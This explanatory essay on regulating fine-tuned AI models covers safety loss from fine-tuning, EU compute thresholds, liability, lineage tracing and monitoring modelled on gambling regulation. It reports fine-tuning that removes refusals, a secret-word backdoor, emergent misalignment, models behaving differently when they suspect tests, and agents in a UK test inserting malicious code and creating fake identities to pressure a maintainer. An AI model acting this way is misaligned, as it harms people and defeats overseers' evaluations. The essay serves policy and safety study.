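In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They gave it 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows how many answers got the worst grade. The figures before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

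| Training data | Worst grade before | Worst grade after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 harmful examples disguised as harmless ones | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary questions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% | 23.9% |

OpenAI's screening stopped none of this. Better screening would have helped with openly harmful data. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples in a larger set of that kind, but none of the disguised examples. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data cut the final figure from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the figure before fine-tuning.

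Testing the finished model can fail too. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of plain requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included three secret words. A developer's tests will therefore probably catch a customer's mistakes more reliably than deliberate attempts to hide harmful behavior.

Those models are out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3 model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Two versions with different amounts of safety training both complied with 0% before fine-tuning. Afterward, the one with less safety training complied with 85.7% and the one with more complied with 59.6%, so the original developer's safety training affects how much safety survives fine-tuning.

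*SafeTune* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the insurance company's case. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that tested only those questions would have missed the drop in refusals.

Larger models don't necessarily lose less safety when fine-tuned. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion.

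### Fine-tunes that stay safe

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, UltraMedical was safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and a Qwen model with 4 billion was safer. Only the smallest, a Llama model with 1 billion, gave more harmful answers on average.

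The choice of training examples also affects safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless training examples by how far each is likely to push a model towards complying with any request. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals. A company can also repair a fine-tuned model afterwards. In *SafeTune*, a weight adjustment that took about three seconds raised the clinical model's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%. But the same method at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical answers, so a repaired model needs testing too.

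### How much the scores vary

An approval should refer to a fine-tuned model's finished weights. If a regulator instead approved a data set and a list of training settings, and let anyone who used them skip the test, it could miss differences in safety between models trained the same way. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, and repeated each run five times with a different random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They then sent each version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two versions that differed only in the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

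In the same experiments, training on harmless data damaged safety much less when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers the model had written itself. This suggests that new content or a new style matters more than training itself.

Automatic graders also make errors. Some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' fine-tuned models had learned to answer in a single letter, and replied to dangerous requests with a meaningless "B". The grading model marked many of these replies as unsafe, although they were useless and gave no help with committing a crime.

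### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Besides making a model refuse less, fine-tuning can cause harmful behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or that someone tired of her husband should consider hiring a killer. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more capable GPT-4.1.

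This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers. The effect also varies by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity could partly predict which questions the fine-tuned model would answer badly.

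The insurance company's data would have to be bad, not just unfamiliar, to cause this. But other researchers have produced the same effect by training models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, and a company's records might contain years of misleading answers to customers. Tern's approval test could easily miss the problem, because models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests. A fine-tuned model might refuse 980 out of 1,000 such requests but give dangerous advice in response to an innocent question.

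### What a fine-tune could inherit

The regulator could let some of the original model's test results apply to a fine-tuned version. Training on insurance conversations is unlikely to give Tern any knowledge of how to make weapons, so the original results on dangerous knowledge would still be a good guide. Someone would have to rerun the tests on refusals and advice, because those earlier results would no longer be reliable.

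A short test would catch the worst cases. If the insurance company's fine-tune lost as much as the clinical model did, its refusal rate would fall from 98% to 68.5%. If the regulator required at least 46 refusals out of 50, a version as good as the original would pass more than 99% of the time, and the damaged one would pass less than once in 10,000 tries. Detecting smaller losses would take the longer test, and detecting the kind of misbehaviour Betley and colleagues found would take different questions.

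### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

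For a standard language model, the guidelines estimate compute like this:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

If Tern has 120 billion weights and its developer trained it on 12.5 trillion tokens, the original training took 6 × (1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.25 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the insurance company's conversations average 1,000 tokens and the company trains on them three times, it processes 60 million tokens and uses about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly one 70,000th of the threshold. The company would need about 1.4 billion conversations to reach the threshold.

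If the insurance company couldn't find out or estimate Tern's original compute, a fixed threshold would apply. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 90 times lower than the threshold calculated for Tern. The company's own compute would still be far below it.

The clinical model in *SafeTune* lost 29.5 points after training on fewer than half as many conversations as the insurance company used. The one-third rule therefore misses changes that greatly affect safety. The Commission says in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

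The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". That is a fair argument against making every small company write technical documentation, but a weaker one against requiring a short safety test. At the GPU price quoted earlier for a small Llama model, generating 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would cost about 24 cents, though Tern would cost more and someone would have to grade the answers.

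The guidelines also argue that a modification above the threshold could change systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. But the experiments on insecure code showed that a very small amount of training can have effects that surprise even specialists.

Crossing the threshold would not always lead to a safety assessment either. If the original model has no systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and are mainly to document it, summarise the new training data and follow a copyright policy. If the original does, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

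Who does the training can matter more than how much they do. Another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of retraining would oblige Tern's developer to notify the Commission. A different company that did the same training on a downloaded copy would stay below the one-third threshold and would normally have no such duty. A draft of the guidelines counted the combined compute in such cases, but the final criterion does not. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg supported the draft's approach because it stopped companies from avoiding the rules by dividing the work.

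Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. A modifier could become a provider either by crossing the threshold or because of what the scan finds. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model for car insurance on data with a skewed mix of customers might count as a provider because the model could discriminate. The scan would catch many cases that the threshold misses. However, they regard well-curated industrial data as generally safe, and a scan of the data alone would also have passed Alpaca and Dolly.

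One option, discussed in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is to measure the change in behaviour directly by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The size of that change would be a better trigger for a safety test than the amount of compute used, as it would be for a developer's own updates.

### Developer, modifier or deployer

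Suppose a chain of insurance brokers puts an insurance company's assistant on its website, and the assistant tells a customer how to burn down a shop and make it look like an accident. The approved version of Tern refuses the same request. The developer made the original model, the insurance company modified it, and the brokers are the deployer, the organisation that uses it with customers.

| | Can it test the fine-tune? | Can it prevent the harm? | Can it pay? |
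|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Yes, on its own service, but not after a download | It can screen data and refuse to run a bad fine-tune; for downloads, it can only make the original sturdier | Usually |
| Modifier | Yes, and it knows the training data | It can choose better data, repair the model or abandon it | An insurance company can, but a hobbyist may not |
| Deployer | Usually only by sending it prompts | It can add a filter or choose another product | Often only for small claims |

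One economic argument for putting the whole duty on the developer is the "least-cost avoider" principle, which assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use it to argue for strict duties on the developers of general-purpose models, because one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting separately. The argument works well for a fine-tuning service, where the developer already has the weights, the tests and the original model for comparison, but badly for downloaded models, because a developer that had to answer for every private fine-tune would probably stop publishing weights.

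When a company downloads a model and fine-tunes it, that company is the natural choice to answer for the new version, since nobody else may know it exists. Hacker and Holweg argue that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" and may be liable for defects. But the company may not know that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and it won't have the regulator's secret test questions.

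The case for giving the deployer the main duty is the weakest, because the brokers can't see how the training changed the model. They do know who their customers are, so it is reasonable to require them to ask for the fine-tuned model's test results and to use the model only for the purpose those tests covered. A deployer can also take on more responsibility by changing the purpose. According to Hacker and Holweg, a company that uses a general-purpose system to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little training was involved.

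Hacker and Holweg recommend that the developer test the original under general conditions and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If somebody keeps a copy of the original, an investigator can send the arson question to both versions. Since the approved version of Tern refuses and the fine-tuned one doesn't, the insurance company would seem to be at fault.

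That comparison is a little unfair to the modifier. If 100 harmless examples can undo a model's refusals, its developer has sold a fragile model. Before approving Tern, the regulator could require the developer to fine-tune it on several ordinary data sets and publish how many refusals remain. The developer would then answer for that result and for every fine-tune on its own service. A modifier who downloaded the weights would answer for testing the finished version, and the regulator would help modifiers too small to do this alone.

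### Records and tests of descent

If someone discovers a phrase that makes Tern answer dangerous requests, the regulator needs to know which other products come from Tern and might have the same fault. Hugging Face already displays "model trees", which link published models to the ones they came from. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used these trees to choose public fine-tunes of two small models for safety tests. Only some of the fine-tunes had safety notes on their pages, and the makers of some had deliberately removed refusals. A model tree therefore helps trace a fault but is not evidence that a fine-tune is safe.

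Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. For Tern, each entry could give the hashes of the original and the fine-tune, the modifier's name, a description of the data, and the test results. The modifier could sign the entry, as publishers sign model files. If another company then fine-tuned the insurance company's version, the entry should compare the result with approved Tern as well as with the insurance company's version. Otherwise, small losses could build up from one version to the next.

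A register won't include people who modify a model without registering, so an inspector may need to test whether one model comes from another. This can be fairly simple if the inspector has both models' weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, while light fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. A weight of 0.73182 in Tern might be 0.73179 in its fine-tune and −0.20514 in an unrelated model. Someone who wanted to hide the connection could rearrange the model's internal units without changing its answers, so the inspector would have to look for matching units before comparing weights.

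Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, often less than 1% of the total. If the company stores the extra weights in a separate file, the main file's hash still matches the approved one. This makes it easy to prove that the fine-tuned version is based on Tern, but an inspector who hashed only the main file would wrongly conclude that the company was running the approved version.

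Distillation is harder to trace because it trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate another's answers, and the two may share no weights. An inspector could look for unusual answers that both models give, but that would be weaker evidence than shared weights. The Commission's guidelines let the new model's maker leave out the compute used to train the model it imitates. Hacker and Holweg would instead presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless there is evidence that it hasn't.

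## Watching behaviour after release

Somebody has to watch what a product does in use, even after an inspector has confirmed that it is an exact copy of the approved version. It may still not behave as the regulator expected, because the tests missed a fault, conditions changed, or someone found a way to exploit it.

### The slot machines that paid too much

On 2 and 3 June 2014, several slot machines at the Lumiere Place Casino in St. Louis paid out far more than they took in. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Russians Engineer a Brilliant Slot Machine Cheat* (2017), which reprints part of a Wired article, the machines ran government-approved software and had awarded no major jackpots.

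They were Mark VI machines, an older Aristocrat model. Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017) reports that when Russia outlawed gambling in 2009, its casinos sold off their machines cheaply. A criminal group in St Petersburg obtained a Mark VI and worked out how its random number generator worked. The generator is a program that starts from one number and combines it with others, such as the time on the machine's clock, so anyone who knows the calculation and all the numbers can predict the results.

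A member of the group filmed about two dozen spins in a casino and sent the video to St Petersburg. Colleagues there calculated the machine's pattern and sent back a list of times to press the button. The player's phone then vibrated a quarter of a second before each one. At Lumiere Place, one man repeatedly turned $20 to $60 into as much as $1,300, and won just over $21,000 in two days.

The group hadn't altered the casino's machines, so a hash check would have found the approved program on every one. Aristocrat said that it could not identify defects in the games and that regulators had approved them against strict technical standards (Wired, quoted in Boing Boing, 2017). The generator worked as its designers intended, but the approved design made its output predictable.

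*Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri) puts the number of casinos at ten or more, in three states. Investigators estimated that one trip could bring in about $100,000 and that the group had made 15 to 20 trips. Three of the men pleaded guilty and received two-year sentences. Fountain (2017) mentions a later case in Singapore, where police arrested six people for using phones to cheat at slot machines.

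Wired credits the casino's accountants with noticing the problem, while the federal prosecutor credits a police corporal working for Missouri's gaming commission. In both accounts, the payouts revealed the scheme.

To address this weakness, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standard now requires machines approved from 1 January 2027 to use a cryptographically secure generator if they generate random numbers in software. Such a generator should resist prediction even by someone who has learned its internal state. Machines approved before that date can keep the older kind.

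### How many bets a check needs

A slot machine's actual return to player (RTP) will differ from the theoretical RTP through luck alone, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation of one bet ÷ √(number of bets)

The standard deviation measures how much the result of a single bet varies. In a game with rare, large prizes, it might be 10 times the stake.

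| Number of bets | Standard error | Range for a sound game, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 percentage points | ±19.6 points |
| 100,000 | 3.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 point | ±2 points |
| 4,000,000 | 0.5 points | ±1 point |

Suppose a fault lowers this game's RTP from 92% to 90%. After 10,000 bets, nobody could tell the fault from bad luck. The check would have about a 50% chance of raising an alert after a million bets, and about a 98% chance after four million.

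Lumiere Place couldn't have waited for a million bets. If one of its machines had a standard deviation of 10 times the stake per bet and took 2,000 bets in a day, the standard error would be 22 percentage points, about three times the casino's usual edge, so the machine could easily lose money that day by chance. But most of that variation comes from large prizes, and these machines had lost money without paying any, which made chance a less likely explanation.

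### Britain's rolling measurements

Since September 2016, Britain has required online gambling companies to monitor the share of stakes their games actually return to players. The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* (2021) suggests measuring this every day over the previous 30 days. An average over many months could hide a fault that a recent update introduced. A company can also measure it over 90 days, which covers more bets and so has a narrower tolerance.

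The tolerance depends on the game's volatility, usually measured by its standard deviation. The Commission's example is a game with a theoretical RTP of 91.68% and a standard deviation of 5.6 stakes. In a month, players wager £1,200,000 and win £1,085,000, an actual RTP of 90.42%. The game passes if they played 400,000 games, because the tolerance is then about 1.7 points either way. Over a million games, the tolerance would be 1.1 points and the same result would raise an alert.

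A game that works correctly will fail about one check in 20 under this method, so the Commission treats a single failure as a reason to look further and repeated failures as stronger evidence of a fault. If each daily check covers the previous 30 days, though, two consecutive checks share 29 days of play, so a second failure the next day adds little evidence.

Companies must not combine figures in a way that hides a fault in one version of a game. The Commission has seen errors that existed only in the mobile version. Suppose a tenth of the million games were played on phones, and the mobile version returned 5 percentage points too little. The combined RTP would be only half a percentage point too low and would trigger an alert about one time in seven. A separate check on the 100,000 mobile games would trigger an alert about four times in five.

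In 2025, a misrouting bug at Anthropic affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first. An average over all requests would barely have changed, but separate figures for each group of servers might have revealed the fault.

The Gambling Commission also expects companies to investigate players' complaints. They can't simply reply that the game passed its tests, because errors can get past testing.

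### Nevada's automatic shutdown

Nevada requires gambling machines to monitor their own payback if a player's skill affects the result. For each paytable, the machine must calculate its actual payback every 10,000 games. If three calculations in a row differ from the theoretical payback by more than 4%, the machine must stop accepting play until someone resolves the error.

The rule doesn't depend on an inspector's visit or the casino's willingness to act. But it uses the same 4% limit for every game, while Britain adjusts the tolerance for volatility. If results roughly follow a bell curve, a game that works correctly and has a standard deviation of 2 stakes has about a one in 10,000 chance of failing its first three calculations. With a standard deviation of 10 stakes, the chance is about one in three. A fixed limit therefore suits only games without very large prizes.

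### Medical AI in use

A medical device's accuracy in use is harder to measure than a slot machine's payback. A casino knows the result of every bet immediately, but a hospital may not find out for months, if ever, that software missed a tumour.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) acknowledged that makers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked how hospitals and companies detect and respond to declining performance, and what should trigger a closer look. The request proposed no new rules.

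MedTech Dive reports that the more than 100 responses were divided. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the industry's argument that manufacturers' quality systems already cover monitoring. Those systems may be enough when a manufacturer looks for problems, but they leave the measuring to the company with the most to lose from a bad result.

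The FDA has since taken several small steps. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper. The agency has also hired ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part in November and gave no timetable. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

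Until such measurements exist, overseers rely heavily on reports of individual errors. In August, ECRI opened its own reporting network to errors involving AI and called for more data on them.

A gradual decline is hard to detect from individual reports. If software that used to find 90% of tumours now finds 85%, each additional miss looks like the ones it has always made. A doctor who trusts the software may not notice a miss. Reports also rarely include how often people use a device, and ten errors in 1,000 uses are much more worrying than ten in a million.

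### What to measure in a chat model

Tern's developer could track several things, each of which can mislead:

| Measurement | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that Tern refuses | The developer | It changes when users ask different questions |
| Share of answers that a filter blocks | Whoever runs the filter | It changes when someone adjusts the filter |
| Complaints and ratings | The developer, or the company whose product uses Tern | Users may reward flattery |
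| Refusals of test requests hidden among ordinary ones | Whoever sends them | Tern or its developer may recognise them |

None of these has an expected value like a slot machine's return to player (RTP), which follows from the odds and stays the same whoever plays. Tern's figures also depend on what people ask. If Tern refuses 0.5% of all requests in May and 0.8% in June, it may have become more cautious, or a news story may have led more people to ask about explosives.

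Somebody also has to decide which answers were harmful, and serious cases are rare. Suppose Tern has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain dangerous help. An automatic grader catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,090 conversations a day, more than 99% of them harmless.

Developers can reduce the number of records that need close review by checking in stages. Anthropic searched its own records this way after four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. A simple search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But Anthropic chose what to search for and used its own model to judge the results.

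A regulator couldn't repeat such a search without access to the records, which may contain users' private conversations. The regulator could instead require the developer to report agreed figures, with outside assessors checking a random sample. If the insurance company ran its fine-tune on its own computers, the developer would have no records to check.

Britain's approach to games without a single RTP is a better model for Tern. In a virtual horse race, the return depends on what players bet on, so the Commission suggests checking how often each horse wins. A regulator could similarly hide 1,000 new dangerous requests in Tern's traffic each month and compare its refusal rate on each topic with the rate at approval. If Tern's true overall refusal rate were still 98%, chance alone would usually move the measured rate by less than a percentage point.

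### Models that recognise tests

Hidden test requests measure a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model treats them like any other request. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to put pressure on its maintainer. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that neither company sells. The maintainer rejected the code, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

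Testers might replay such a scenario with newer models and find that the models attack less often but also say more often that they are being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. Their lower attack rate would be a sound basis for approval only in the first case.

The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better only when a situation looks like a test. An approval based on their lower attack rate would be sound only if they are safer.

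Suppose that in 600 of its 1,000 test conversations, Tern says it suspects a test and refuses the request. It refuses 380 of the other 400 requests. The total is still 980, but Tern refuses only 95% of requests when it doesn't mention a test. This doesn't prove that Tern behaves better for examiners, since the requests that look most like tests may also be the most obviously dangerous. The regulator could investigate by rewriting the 600 requests to look more natural and sending them again. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

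Earlier work by AISI was more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But UK AISI acknowledges that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. It is also still working on ways to measure whether models recognise its tests.

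A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. A model that believes its targets are simulated may do real damage. The best check on both problems is to examine a random sample of real conversations afterwards, because those were not tests.

### Going back to an earlier version

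When monitoring finds a serious fault, someone must be able to withdraw the model quickly. Health Data Management's account of the ECRI contract separates three decisions a hospital should assign in advance: overriding a device at once, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use. For Tern, an engineer on duty could make the first decision without asking a manager. The regulator should be able to order a suspension if the developer refuses, and nobody should restore the suspended version until an outside laboratory has tested it.

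The companies that build on Tern also need to know about incidents. Britain requires game suppliers to tell casinos about incidents that force a game offline, and contracts must make clear who is responsible for monitoring.

Disabling a slot machine can be much faster than restoring an earlier AI model. In Nevada, a central server must be able to disable a slot machine as soon as the server finds an invalid program on it. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt to limit the damage, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. A regulator could therefore set separate deadlines, perhaps one hour to restrict a dangerous function and one day to restore an earlier version.

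To be able to switch back to an earlier version, the developer must keep everything that shaped its answers, including the system prompt, filters, settings and server software. Storage is unlikely to be a problem. A model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten versions would fit on a few ordinary disks. Keeping enough computers ready to serve the old version to every user costs much more. The developer should also practise switching back, check the hashes of the restored files and rerun a short safety test.

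Restoring an old version can bring back old faults. If the retrained checkpoint of 20 June had stopped the phrase from making Tern answer dangerous requests, going back to the 1 March version would make the phrase work again unless the developer kept the separate filter in place. The developer also can't roll back copies that other companies have downloaded.

Sometimes there is no good version to go back to. The Mark VI's weakness was in its approved design, and many casinos could not afford to replace the machines. According to the Wired article, it made financial sense for them to keep the popular old machines running and accept an occasional loss to cheats. If Tern's fault had been there since 1 March, the regulator would have to decide whether a filter was enough protection or whether to withdraw Tern until the developer had trained a better version.
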